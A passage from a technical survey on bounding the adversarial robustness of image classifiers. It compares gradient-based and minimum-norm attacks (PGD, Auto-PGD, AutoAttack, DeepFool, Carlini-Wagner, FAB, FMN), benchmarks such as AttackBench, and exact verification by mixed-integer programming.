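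That is reassuring only because the region is so large. If 1% of starts led to the nearest boundary, ten restarts would all miss it 90% of the time, and it would take about 300 to find it with 95% probability. For a real image, nobody knows the percentage in advance. According to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), Madry and colleagues argued that PGD with random restarts approximates the strongest attack that uses only gradients, and PGD remains the standard reference attack for l∞ robustness. Even if they are right, the strongest gradient-only attack can still miss an adversarial example.

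### Which loss to maximise

Let z be the network's list of class scores, also called logits, and y the correct class. The usual loss in training is cross-entropy, which is also a common choice for attacks:

CE = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) = −log p_y

where p_y is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, explain how this loss can fail. Its gradient is (p_y − 1)∇z_y plus the sum of pᵢ∇zᵢ over the other classes. When the network is very confident, p_y is close to 1, the other probabilities are close to 0, and the whole gradient almost vanishes.

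Confidence of this kind has nothing to do with robustness. If a network gives an input scores of 5, 3 and 1, multiplying all its scores by 100 changes none of its predictions and leaves ε* the same, but the probability of the second class drops from 12% to about 10⁻⁸⁷. In 32-bit arithmetic this rounds to zero, which leaves the attack with no direction to follow. This is one form of gradient masking, which a later section covers. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 network with this problem that classified 81.3% of the unperturbed test images correctly. An attack with cross-entropy at ε = 0.031 reduced its accuracy only to 79.7%, while an attack with a different loss reduced it to 41.2%.

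One alternative is the Carlini-Wagner (CW) loss, which is the highest score among the wrong classes minus z_y. That is simply −g(x), so it is positive exactly when the attack has succeeded. Its gradient doesn't vanish as the network becomes more confident, though it still changes with the scale of the scores. Croce and Hein proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which divides by another difference of scores:

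DLR = −(z_y − maxᵢ≠y zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. For scores of 5, 3 and 1 with the first class correct, DLR is −2/4 = −0.5, and it stays at −0.5 if one multiplies all the scores by 100 or adds 7 to each. It needs at least three classes, so it cannot be used on the toy network.

An attack can also target a particular wrong class t by replacing the highest wrong-class score in the numerator with z_t and changing the denominator to z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2. A targeted attack usually runs once for each of several classes, which takes more computation but makes the search try different directions.

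### Auto-PGD and AutoAttack

Croce and Hein also replaced PGD's fixed step size. Their Auto-PGD starts with a step of 2ε, the full width of the box, and periodically checks whether to halve it. With a budget of 100 iterations, the checks come after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. Auto-PGD halves the step if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since then and the step size was not reduced at the last check. After each halving, it returns to the best point so far. It also adds momentum by making each move 75% new step and 25% repetition of the previous move. The user chooses only the number of iterations, and because the first step is a multiple of ε, Auto-PGD adapts to each perturbation size in a grid.

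Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 networks trained for l∞ robustness. The six versions differed in step size and momentum. The figures below are average robust accuracies, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

| | Cross-entropy | CW | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, most successful version | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| Auto-PGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

The choice of loss mattered more than the step rule. Replacing PGD with Auto-PGD gained one or two percentage points, while replacing cross-entropy with either of the other losses gained four or five.

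AutoAttack runs four attacks on each image and counts the image as broken if any of them succeeds.

| Part | Method | Budget per image |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Follows gradients, any wrong class | 100 iterations |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | Follows gradients towards 9 wrong classes in turn | 9 × 100 iterations |
| FAB, targeted | Minimises the perturbation (next section) | 9 × 100 iterations |
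| Square Attack | Random search using only the scores, no gradients | 5,000 runs of the network |

Croce and Hein tested it on 49 networks from published defence papers, without adapting any settings to the individual defences. For all but one network, it found a lower robust accuracy than the paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight.

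Combining the attacks matters because each can miss images that another breaks. On one CIFAR-10 defence with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%, FAB broke no images, the two versions of Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to 40.0% and 32.3%, and Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, reduced it to 20.4%. All four together reduced it to 18.5%, so the other attacks broke some images that Square Attack missed. For the same reason, the upper bound for each image should be the smallest one found by any attack.

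Running only some of AutoAttack's attacks saves time but can loosen the upper bound for an image. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) drops FAB as ineffective against the networks it studies. It also tests only a quarter of the images, which does not loosen the bound for any image tested. Its robust accuracies are about 0.5% higher than those on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses the full AutoAttack.

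### Cheaper versions from 2025 and 2026

PGD spends nearly all of its time on images for which it never finds an adversarial example. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) reports that on such images the search often enters a cycle. With a fixed step size and no momentum, the next point depends only on the current one, so if PGD returns to a point it has already visited, it will repeat the same points forever. It has already checked that all of them are correctly classified, so stopping there cannot change the result. In the toy run at ε = 0.4, PGD stays at x = 0.4, which is the simplest case, a cycle of length one. In practice, the program stores a short fingerprint (a hash) of each perturbation and stops when one recurs.

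Doldo and colleagues tested 12 robustly trained networks with up to 1,000 steps per image. The early stop did not change the robust accuracy of any network. On one large CIFAR-100 network it cut the number of steps by 96%, from 4.83 million to 184,000, and the running time by the same proportion. On the five ImageNet networks it cut the steps by between 42% and 92%. Two of the four CIFAR-100 networks hardly ever produced cycles, and there the reduction was less than 2%. On the images it broke, PGD needed a median of two or three steps, depending on the network, so a program should also stop at the first success. Doldo and colleagues point out that the standard implementations in three popular libraries continue after the first success.

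Their further claim that plain PGD is often stronger than Auto-PGD is less convincing. On a CIFAR-10 network by Carmon and colleagues, they report a robust accuracy of 69.35% for Auto-PGD with 500 iterations per image, against 62.02% for PGD. But Croce and Hein had already lowered that network's robust accuracy to 61.74% with 100 iterations of Auto-PGD, at the same ε and with the same loss. Auto-PGD's much weaker result with five times as many iterations suggests a problem in the set-up. The comparison also used only cross-entropy, which was Auto-PGD's weakest loss in Croce and Hein's tests.

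Targeted attacks still take the most computation in Auto-PGD. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, April 2026) showed that an untargeted attack can perform very close to them. The simplest version uses cross-entropy for the initial gradient, where it gives a strong push, and DLR for every later iteration. The improved version, A+, also begins with a few steps that push the image away from the class currently ranked tenth. The table gives robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 and running time on one H100 GPU for three networks of the same architecture. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers.

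| Dataset | Cross-entropy | DLR | A+ | Targeted DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 70.28% in 272 s | 68.23% in 276 s | 67.44% in 275 s | 67.29% in 1,938 s |
| CIFAR-100 | 44.06% in 213 s | 39.59% in 216 s | 38.94% in 215 s | 38.81% in 1,241 s |
| SVHN | 68.27% in 732 s | 66.21% in 739 s | 64.72% in 742 s | 64.02% in 4,965 s |

In 11 of the study's 12 network and norm settings, A+ was within 0.2 percentage points of the targeted attack, and in the other, on SVHN, it was within 0.7. It was 1.7 to 8 times as fast across all 12. Swapping the order of the losses made the attack worse than plain DLR.

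The two studies seem to use the same CIFAR-100 network, since the architecture and the accuracy on unperturbed images (75.22%) match. Its robust accuracy was 48.19% under PGD with the early stop, 42.88% under A+ and 42.70% under the targeted attack. So PGD with cross-entropy, though it takes little compute, missed adversarial examples for more than 5% of the test images. A sensible order is to run PGD with the early stop first, then A+ on the images for which it finds no adversarial example, and the targeted attack on those that remain.

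### Searching the grid with an attack

Attack results, unlike exact ones, need not be monotone in ε. An attack that succeeds at 3/255 may fail at 5/255 because it starts from a different point or because larger steps take it to a different part of the box. A success still proves that an adversarial example exists at every larger size, but a binary search that moves up after a failure skips the remaining smaller sizes, where an adversarial example may still exist.

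The toy network shows how much this can loosen the bound. The example uses a grid of 15 sizes, from 0.05 to 0.75 in steps of 0.05, and an attack that makes one random start per query and takes enough steps to reach the edge of the box. A tie does not count as a success, so the best possible bound on this grid is 0.35. The table gives the probability of ending with each bound.

| Search | Sizes queried | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
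|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | 4 | 13% | 24% | 10% | 15% | 38% |
| Downward scan, stopping at the first failure | 6 to 10 | 2% | 4% | 10% | 24% | 60% |
| Scan of the whole grid | 15 | 36% | 24% | 16% | 10% | 15% |
| Downward scan from the last adversarial example | 6 or 10 | 43% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 57% |
| The same, plus a new random start at each size | 6 or 10 | 96% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% |

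Binary search begins at 0.40, where it fails with probability 0.625, and after that failure it tests only sizes of 0.45 or more. A downward scan that stops at its first failure does even worse, because it needs a successful start at 0.50, another at 0.45 and so on. Scanning the whole grid tests every size, but on the 200-value MNIST grid this takes 200 queries, compared with eight for binary search.

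If the attack starts from the last adversarial example, it doesn't have to get lucky again at each size. Suppose it has found x = −0.38 at ε = 0.40. Projecting that point onto the box of size 0.35 gives −0.35, which is still misclassified, so the next query takes a single run of the network. However, the search stays on the side where it began. From x = 0.6, projection leads to 0.55 and then to 0.50, where the margin is exactly zero and the search gets stuck. Adding a new random start at each size can let the search change sides, provided that it projects every adversarial example found so far onto the smaller box, not just the latest one.

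With ten random starts per query, binary search also ends at 0.35 about 98% of the time, using 40 attack runs. These percentages depend on the width of the region to the left of −0.1 and will be different for a real image. The order of the methods is less specific to this example, because each independent start gives another chance to find an adversarial example, and carrying examples down to smaller perturbation sizes keeps the search from losing what it has already found.

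An attack can give consistent answers and still produce a poor bound. On this grid, an attack that always starts at x₀ = 0 fails at every size up to 0.50 and succeeds at every size from 0.55. Its answers are monotone, but its bound is 83% above ε*.

Studies that run an attack at several fixed perturbation sizes in effect scan a small grid. For example, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) runs AutoAttack at various l∞ sizes on 1,024 images per network. Such studies can improve their results without extra computation if they count each image that the attack breaks at one size as broken at all larger sizes.

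### Tightening a bound afterwards

An attack that succeeds at one grid value usually provides a smaller upper bound than that value. The first step in finding it is to measure the adversarial example's distance from x₀. Doldo and colleagues started at the unperturbed image and took steps of ε/4, and on every network at least half of the successfully attacked images were misclassified within three steps. Each of those adversarial examples is at most 3ε/4 from the original, so measuring the distance lowers the bound by at least a quarter. The gain is smaller with random starts, which already place some pixels near the edge of the box.

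The next improvement is to move the point towards x₀ for as long as it stays misclassified. If x′ is the adversarial example and d its distance, the points on the line between them are

x(t) = x₀ + t(x′ − x₀), for t between 0 and 1,

and x(t) is at distance t·d. All of these points are valid inputs if x₀ and x′ are. A binary search on t keeps one end that is correctly classified and one that is misclassified, and tests the midpoint. Each test is one run of the network, with no gradient to compute, and ten tests reduce the interval to about a thousandth of d.

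Starting from x′ = −0.38 in the toy network, the search goes as follows.

| Point tested | Margin | Upper bound on ε* afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| −0.190 | 0.660 | 0.380 |
| −0.285 | 0.090 | 0.380 |
| −0.3325 | −0.195 | 0.3325 |
| −0.3088 | −0.053 | 0.3088 |
| −0.2969 | 0.019 | 0.3088 |
| −0.3028 | −0.017 | 0.3028 |

Six runs of the network lower the bound from 0.38 to within 1% of ε*, much closer than the grid step of 0.05 would allow. Starting from x′ = 0.6, the same procedure gets no lower than 0.5, because the whole line is on the wrong side.

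On a real network, the line can cross the boundary several times, and the search may converge to a crossing that is not the nearest to x₀. The bound is still valid because the network always misclassifies the outer end of the interval. The recorded value should therefore be the distance from x₀ to the outer end of the final interval, not to its midpoint.

Scaling a perturbation down to l∞ size s shrinks every pixel's change in proportion, but only changes larger than s need to shrink. Capping reduces those to s and leaves the rest as they are, so it keeps at least as much of every pixel's change as scaling does. A capped perturbation often has a better chance of still fooling the network, though this is not guaranteed, and trying both methods takes little compute. They give the same result when every pixel has changed by the same amount, as after a single FGSM step without clipping.

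Tightening after each success also lets the grid search skip more sizes than the measured distance alone would.

### Attacks and verifiers in VERONA

VERONA, the package that Bosman and colleagues released, lets users run the same search with an attack or a verifier. It supports the attacks FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack, although AutoAttack needs a separate installation. The optional auto-verify plug-in adds the verifiers nnenum, AB-CROWN, VeriNet and Oval-BaB. Users can also add their own attacks and verifiers.

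In the source code in the ADA Research Group's *API* documentation, a wrapper for attacks takes the verifier's place. It runs the attack at the requested ε, passes the resulting image through the network and compares the prediction with the correct label. It returns SAT if the two differ and UNSAT if they match.

An attack therefore returns UNSAT when it fails to find an adversarial example, whereas a verifier returns it only after proving that none exists. According to a comment in the code, attacks and verifiers currently share the same result strings. The binary search treats both results the same way, so it discards the lower half of the grid after a failed attack, with the consequences described above.

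Several details matter to anyone using VERONA with an attack:

- The result field called epsilon holds the largest size with the answer UNSAT. With a verifier this is a lower bound on ε*. With an attack it is not a bound at all, and the field to use is smallest_sat_value.
- If no query returns SAT, the binary search sets smallest_sat_value to the largest size in the grid, as though an adversarial example had turned up there. VERONA saves the answer to each query by default, so users can check that at least one of them was SAT.
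- The alternative, iterative search queries every size in the grid. With an attack it can return an UNSAT value above the smallest SAT value, which is a direct sign of non-monotone answers. Binary search can never show this, because it stops looking below a failure and above a success.
- The attack wrapper returns the new label and the running time but not the adversarial image. Measuring its distance and moving it towards x₀ would take a small change to the wrapper.

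## Upper bounds from attacks that minimise the perturbation

A minimum-norm attack tries to make the perturbation itself as small as possible, so it needs no grid. In the notation of the first section, it tries to solve

minimise ‖x − x₀‖ over all valid x with g(x) < 0.

The result is one distance per input, which is an upper bound on ε* and also gives the attack's answer at every perturbation size.

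Gradient descent can't solve this problem directly, because misclassification is a yes/no condition with no gradient to follow. The attacks below get around this in different ways.

### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, replaced the network at each step with its linear approximation, whose nearest boundary has a simple formula. Let c be the predicted class and j another class. The gradient difference wⱼ = ∇fⱼ − ∇f_c lists how fast class j gains on class c as each input value rises. If no input value changes by more than d, class j can gain at most d·‖wⱼ‖₁, where the l₁ norm ‖wⱼ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in wⱼ. To draw level, it has to gain f_c − f_j. The l∞ distance to the boundary with class j is therefore

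dⱼ = (f_c(x) − fⱼ(x)) / ‖wⱼ‖₁.

DeepFool calculates dⱼ for every other class, chooses the class with the smallest dⱼ and moves to x + dⱼ·sign(wⱼ). If the network still predicts c, DeepFool computes new gradients at the new point and repeats the step from there. *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) gives the step for the l₂ norm, or straight-line distance, as (f_c − fⱼ)·wⱼ / ‖wⱼ‖₂².

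Take a linear classifier with three input values, all at 0.5. Class c leads class A by 0.6 and class B by 0.4.

| Class | Lead of c | Gradient difference | l₁ norm | l∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | (2, −1, 1) | 4 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.4 | (1, 0.5, −0.5) | 2 | 0.20 |

The boundary with A is nearer, although B has the higher score. DeepFool raises the first and third values by 0.15 and lowers the second by 0.15, which gives (0.65, 0.35, 0.65). Class A gains 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.6 and ties with c. A tie is not a misclassification, so the attack has to go slightly further.

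For this classifier, 0.15 is exactly ε*, because no smaller change can make it predict either of the other classes. However, the formula ignores the limits on pixel values. If the first value were 0.95 and the scores were the same, it could rise by only 0.05, and the other two would have to change by 0.25 to compensate.

In a deep network, the slopes change as the input moves, so a step can land short of the boundary or well past it. Each step also heads for the boundary nearest to the current point, which may not be the one nearest to x₀. DeepFool stops at the first misclassified point without trying to shorten the perturbation. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes DeepFool as a heuristic with no guarantee of finding the smallest perturbation.

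Even a step that lands exactly on a decision boundary can miss the nearest one. In the toy network from the first section, the margin at x₀ = 0 is 1 and its slope is −2, so DeepFool jumps to the boundary at x = 0.5, although ε* = 0.3. The gradient at 0 does not reflect the ReLU that switches on at −0.1 and creates the nearer boundary at −0.3.

### Carlini-Wagner

The attack that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner introduced in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) turns the yes/no condition into a penalty. In its untargeted form it minimises

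‖x − x₀‖₂² + λ·max(g(x), 0),

where λ is a weight that the attack has to find. (The original paper calls it c.) The second term pushes x towards the boundary. Once x is misclassified that term is zero, and, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) points out, the attack then works only on reducing the distance.

If λ is too small, the attack settles on a point that the network still classifies correctly. In the toy network, descent from 0 stops at x = λ for any λ below 0.5. With λ = 0.3, the margin there is still 0.4. When λ is 0.5 or more, descent reaches the boundary at 0.5. The attack therefore runs repeatedly, raising λ after a failure and lowering it after a success, and keeps the closest adversarial example from all the runs. This takes many model calls. In *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, Pintor, Brendel and colleagues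 (2021) allowed nine values of λ with up to 250 iterations each.

For any λ above 0.1, the toy objective is lowest at the nearer boundary, x = −0.3. With λ = 0.5, its value is 0.09 there and 0.25 at x = 0.5. Descent from 0 still moves right, towards x = 0.5, so in this case the search misses the minimum at the nearer boundary.

The l∞ norm needs a different distance term, because its gradient is nonzero only for the pixel with the largest change. Carlini and Wagner's l∞ attack penalises every change above a threshold and gradually lowers the threshold.

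### Attacks that follow the boundary

The Brendel-Bethge attack (BB), from *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019), starts from a point that is already misclassified, such as an image of another class. A binary search on the line to x₀ brings it close to the boundary, and the attack then moves along the boundary towards x₀. At each point xₖ it chooses the step s that solves

minimise ‖xₖ + s − x₀‖ subject to g(xₖ) + ∇g(xₖ)·s = 0 and ‖s‖₂ ≤ ρ,

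with xₖ + s also a valid input. The first condition keeps the new point on the linearised boundary, and the second limits the step to a radius ρ within which the linear approximation should be reasonable.

Croce and Hein's FAB, from *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), starts at or near x₀ and linearises the network as DeepFool does. Let P(z) be the valid point on the linearised boundary that is nearest to z. Leaving out a small overshoot, the FAB step is

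xₖ₊₁ = (1 − α)·P(xₖ) + α·P(x₀).

With α = 0, this is a DeepFool step. A positive α pulls each new point towards the part of the boundary nearest to the original input x₀. When FAB finds an adversarial example, it moves part of the way back to x₀ and continues from there.

The boundary an attack finds can depend on its starting point. In the toy network, BB starting at −0.8 reaches −0.3 with the initial binary search alone, but from 0.8 it ends at 0.5. Running BB from several images of different classes therefore gives it a better chance of finding the smallest perturbation.

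### Attacks that adapt the allowed size

The last family works like PGD with a box that grows and shrinks during the run. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018) introduced the idea for the l₂ norm as DDN. After each gradient step, DDN rescales the perturbation δ to length ε:

xₖ = x₀ + εₖ·δₖ/‖δₖ‖₂, with εₖ₊₁ = (1 − γ)εₖ if xₖ is misclassified and (1 + γ)εₖ if it is not.

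Pintor and colleagues extended this to other norms, including l∞, in their fast minimum-norm attack (FMN). FMN sets the allowed size according to the state of the search:

| State of the search | New allowed size εₖ |
|---|---|
| No adversarial example found yet | ‖x − x₀‖ + g(x)/‖∇g(x)‖_q |
| One found earlier, current point correctly classified | (1 + γₖ)·εₖ₋₁ |
| Current point misclassified | (1 − γₖ)·εₖ₋₁, or the best distance so far if that is smaller |

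For the l∞ norm, q is 1, so the first rule adds DeepFool's estimate of the remaining distance. FMN then takes a gradient step to lower the margin and projects the result onto the new box. The fraction γₖ shrinks during the run, which reduces the oscillations around the boundary.

Suppose FMN has reached x = −0.38 in the toy network, and γ is 10% at first and 5% later. FMN reduces ε to 0.342, then 0.308, then 0.277. The network classifies the point at −0.277 correctly, so FMN increases ε to 0.291 and then 0.305, where the attack succeeds. The upper bound is now 0.305, within 2% of ε*. Starting from x₀ = 0, however, FMN's first estimate is 0.5, and the run ends near the boundary on the right. FMN can also start from an adversarial example, and Pintor and colleagues tried both kinds of start with every setting.

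### Comparisons at equal numbers of model calls

Pintor and colleagues ran each attack on 1,000 test images, allowing at least 1,000 forward passes (runs of the network) per attempt. They chose the settings in two ways: separately for each image, by keeping the best of 10 to 16 attempts, or once for the whole dataset. The table gives median l∞ distances for three robustly trained networks, and smaller values are tighter upper bounds.

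| Network | Choice of settings | FAB | BB | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Madry and colleagues | per image | 0.337 | 0.330 | 0.339 |
| | whole dataset | 0.365 | 0.336 | 0.357 |
| CIFAR-10, Madry and colleagues | per image | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| | whole dataset | 0.038 | 0.044 | 0.034 |
| CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues | per image | 0.043 | 0.041 | 0.040 |
| | whole dataset | 0.052 | 0.054 | 0.042 |

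With settings chosen for each image, the three attacks perform almost equally well. Most of FMN's advantage on CIFAR-10 comes from being less sensitive to its settings, which matters to anyone who can't run a dozen attempts per image. FMN also converged quickly. Under l∞, it came within 10% of its final value after 5 to 34 forward passes, depending on the network.

Counting only forward passes favours some attacks, because computing gradients takes backward passes too. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) therefore counts both and allows 2,000 passes in total per image. It tests 102 implementations of the main gradient-based attacks on five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet networks, mostly with default settings. Its software wraps the network, counts the calls and records the closest adversarial example of the whole run, which matters because some implementations return the final point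 of the search even when an earlier one was closer to the original image.

The comparison included fixed-size attacks, which, like those in the second section, were run with a search that doubles and halves ε. The search starts at 1/255 for l∞ and splits the 2,000 passes among ten values of ε.

AttackBench scores each attack by its optimality, which compares its distances with the smallest distance that any attack found for each image. Let d be the attack's distance for an image, d* the smallest distance found and E the largest d* in the set. Rewriting the definition, which uses areas under robust-accuracy curves, gives

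optimality = sum of max(E − d, 0) / sum of (E − d*),

over the images that the network classifies correctly. These are the average scores for l∞.

| Attack | Kind | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, targeted | fixed size with search | 97.6% | 99.2% |
| Auto-PGD | fixed size with search | 97.5% | 97.0% |
| Iterative FGSM | fixed size with search | 94.6% | 98.0% |
| PDPGD | minimum norm | 90.8% | 98.2% |

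PDPGD adjusts a weight like Carlini and Wagner's λ during a single run. FMN was third on ImageNet, at about 98%, and missed the top five on CIFAR-10. So for l∞, the best fixed-size attacks did better than the minimum-norm attacks, even though they divided their budget among ten sizes. Under the l₂ norm, DDN and Auto-PGD tied on CIFAR-10 at 92.9%.

Optimality is useful for ranking attacks on the same images, but it is a poor guide to the error on a typical image. A score of 97% does not mean that the bounds are within 3% of the best ones. Suppose the smallest distances found for three images are 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06, and an attack's distances are each 50% larger. Its optimality is 50%. Adding a very robust image with a smallest distance of 0.50, on which the attack is also 50% too high, makes E much larger and raises the optimality to 96%. The reference values are also only the best that the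 tested attacks found, so they may lie above ε*.

Some of the low scores reflect the implementation or the network more than the method. The Foolbox implementation of BB averaged 32% on CIFAR-10. It made no backward passes on two of the networks, so it never computed the gradients it needs to follow the boundary. It scored 90.7% on a network where it averaged 634 backward passes. DeepFool's design better explains its score of 46.8%, since it stopped after about 260 of the 2,000 passes.

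FAB scored 98.4% on one robust network and below 1% on another, whose defence works by obscuring the gradients. It found adversarial examples for nearly all images on the second network, but they were very far from the originals. PGD scored between 76% and 87% on that network, depending on the implementation. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* that FAB resists gradient masking and is more reliable than PGD. FAB does resist one form of masking, since multiplying all the network's output scores by 100 leaves its steps unchanged. But FAB uses the gradients to build a linear approximation of the network, which doesn't help if the gradients are misleading.

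Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, combined several minimum-norm attacks and compared the combination with AutoAttack. They used 17 networks to decide how many calls each attack should get and tested the combination on 13 others, with 1,000 images per network. Their l∞ combination includes FMN, PDPGD and APGD_min, a new version of Auto-PGD that shrinks and grows the allowed perturbation size as FMN does.

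With 12,000 calls per image, the combination matched or beat AutoAttack's optimality on 10 of the 13 test networks, with a mean of 99.6% against 99.2%. At the single ε that AutoAttack normally uses, it matched or beat AutoAttack on only five, and its robust accuracy was 0.2 percentage points worse on average. Both differences are small, and the first is less certain because Scionis and colleagues had to reconstruct AutoAttack's curve by running it at ten values of ε and drawing straight lines between the results. AutoAttack used between 192 and 6,691 calls per image at its usual ε, depending on the network, so running it at ten values can easily take more than 12,000.

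Scionis and colleagues also suggest a way to save calls when comparing two networks. They reject a candidate as less robust if its curve after 4,000 calls already lies below an established network's curve after 12,000. More calls can only lower the candidate's curve. But the established network's curve is also an upper bound, which a better attack might lower further, so the comparison is good evidence but not proof.

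### Measuring adversarial distance with a standard library

In *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Siedel, Gupta and Morozov (2024) tested how well the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a popular Python library, can estimate ε* from above and below. They used three CIFAR-10 networks: one with standard training, one with extra training on randomly altered images (which they call the robust model), and one trained on adversarial examples.

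For the upper bound, they took very small PGD steps and stopped as soon as the class changed. They then ran a second attack and kept the smaller distance for each image. This attack was HopSkipJump, which uses only the network's outputs, for l∞; Carlini-Wagner for l₂; and the related EAD for l₁. They estimated the lower bound with the CLEVER score, the statistical method from the first section.

In their tests, large steps made the distances cluster at a few values and overestimate the minimum, while smaller steps gave tighter bounds but took longer. They chose a step of 0.0003 for l∞. The standard network's mean distance was 0.0052, or about 17 such steps. A step of one brightness level (0.0039) would have been three-quarters of that distance.

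The robust model's mean distance was 0.0102, about twice the other network's. At the usual ε of 8/255, the two networks had robust accuracies of 0% and 1.4%, which show almost none of that difference.

Several of ART's attacks are poorly suited to finding the smallest perturbation. In a comparison on 20 images, DeepFool, NewtonFool and EAD often returned large l∞ perturbations, and even the iterative FGSM that ART provides for measuring distance was not competitive. Siedel and colleagues excluded ART's versions of PGD and AutoAttack as unsuitable because they continued to the full ε after the class had changed. This judgement is too strong, since a search over ε makes such attacks usable, and they performed best for l∞ in AttackBench. But Cinà and colleagues also found that ART's Auto-PGD scored only 26% under the l₁ norm on CIFAR-10, against 91% for the original code. ART defaults to five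 restarts instead of one, which used up the budget before the search reached small perturbations.

The CLEVER score can exceed ε*, so it does not prove a lower bound. For the robust model under l∞, 54% of the scores were higher than the distance of an adversarial example that the attacks had already found, which is impossible for a true lower bound. Even the mean score, 0.0128, was above the mean attack distance of 0.0102. For the standard network under l₂, going from the smallest sample to the largest reduced the share of scores above the attack distance from 37% to 15%, but increased the running time for 500 images from 15 minutes to 18.5 hours. The true error rate may be higher, because this check misses scores that lie above ε* but below the attack distance.

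For about 4% of the images, the attacks found no adversarial example for the adversarially trained network. Siedel and colleagues gave these images the largest distance found for any other image, which is a placeholder and not an upper bound.

### Which kind of attack to use

Fixed-size attacks are better for measuring robust accuracy at one or two known sizes, because they spend all their computation on those sizes and their results are directly comparable with published benchmarks. They are also safer if a defence may be distorting the gradients, because AutoAttack includes the gradient-free Square Attack, whereas the pool of Scionis and colleagues has only gradient-based attacks. A grid of sizes is also convenient if a verifier will later run at the same sizes, or if only 8-bit images count as valid.

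A minimum-norm attack is preferable when ε* could be almost anywhere or varies widely between inputs. One run gives each input its own upper bound, with no search range or step to choose, and FMN converges quickly enough to be a good first pass over a large set. Minimum-norm attacks are also easier to run in batches. A search over ε soon needs different values of ε for different images in a batch, and of the six libraries that Cinà and colleagues tested, only Adversarial Library supports this for fixed-size attacks.

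For the tightest l∞ bound on a single input, it makes sense to use both a minimum-norm attack and Auto-PGD. If the minimum-norm attack gives a bound of 0.034, for example, Auto-PGD can then search the box of size 0.033. If it finds an adversarial example, the bound drops and the next search can use a smaller box.

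## Exact values and lower bounds from complete verification

To answer a query at size ε, a complete verifier must determine whether the score margin g(x) is positive for every valid input in the box. It can stop once it proves that the margin is positive everywhere or finds an input where the margin is negative, so it doesn't need the exact minimum.

### The toy network by cases

The toy network has the margin g(x) = 1 − 2x − 8·ReLU(−x − 0.1). The first section's proof for ε = 0.25 considered two cases, ReLU on and ReLU off, and the same two cases settle any query with ε above 0.1. The smallest margin is 1.8 − 6ε (at x = −ε) when the ReLU is on and 1 − 2ε (at x = ε) when it is off.

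| Query | Smallest margin, ReLU on | Smallest margin, ReLU off | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.05 | cannot occur | 0.90 | robust |
| ε = 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.50 | robust |
| ε = 0.35 | −0.30 | 0.30 | adversarial example at x = −0.35 |

The two expressions reach zero at ε = 0.3 and ε = 0.5, and the smaller value is ε*.

For ε up to 0.1, the ReLU is stable, so there is only one case. In a real network, a larger box can make many more units unstable. Each unstable unit can double the number of cases, so verifiers need ways to rule out large groups of cases at once.

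### The query as a mixed-integer program

A mixed-integer program minimises a linear function under linear constraints, with some of the variables restricted to whole numbers. Good general-purpose solvers for such programs already exist. A network's weights and biases are linear, which leaves only the ReLUs to encode. For a unit y = max(z, 0) whose input z lies between known bounds l < 0 and u > 0, Tjeng and colleagues use a binary variable a, which is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off:

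y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a), a ∈ {0, 1}.

If a = 0, the third constraint forces y down to 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. If a = 1, the second and fourth constraints together give y = z, and the first requires z ≥ 0. The constraints therefore allow exactly what the ReLU computes. To complete the query, Tjeng and colleagues add the limits of the box, the valid pixel range and the condition that another class scores higher. An adversarial example exists if and only if the program has a solution.

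The solver first lets each a take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves a linear program that it can solve quickly. If this relaxed program has no solution, the original has none either, which proves the query robust. Otherwise the solver sets one of the binary variables to 0 and then to 1, and repeats the process on the two smaller problems.

How often the solver has to branch depends on l and u. The relaxed constraints allow y to rise as high as the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u), which is u(z − l)/(u − l). In the toy network at ε = 0.25, z runs from −0.35 to 0.15, so the line is 0.3(0.25 − x). The margin is then at least 0.4 + 0.4x, which is never below 0.3 in the box, and this proves robustness without branching. If the encoding used the looser but still valid bounds −0.35 and 0.35, the line would be 0.5(0.25 − x) and the guaranteed margin would drop to 2x. This is −0.5 at the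 left edge of the box, so the solver would have to branch.

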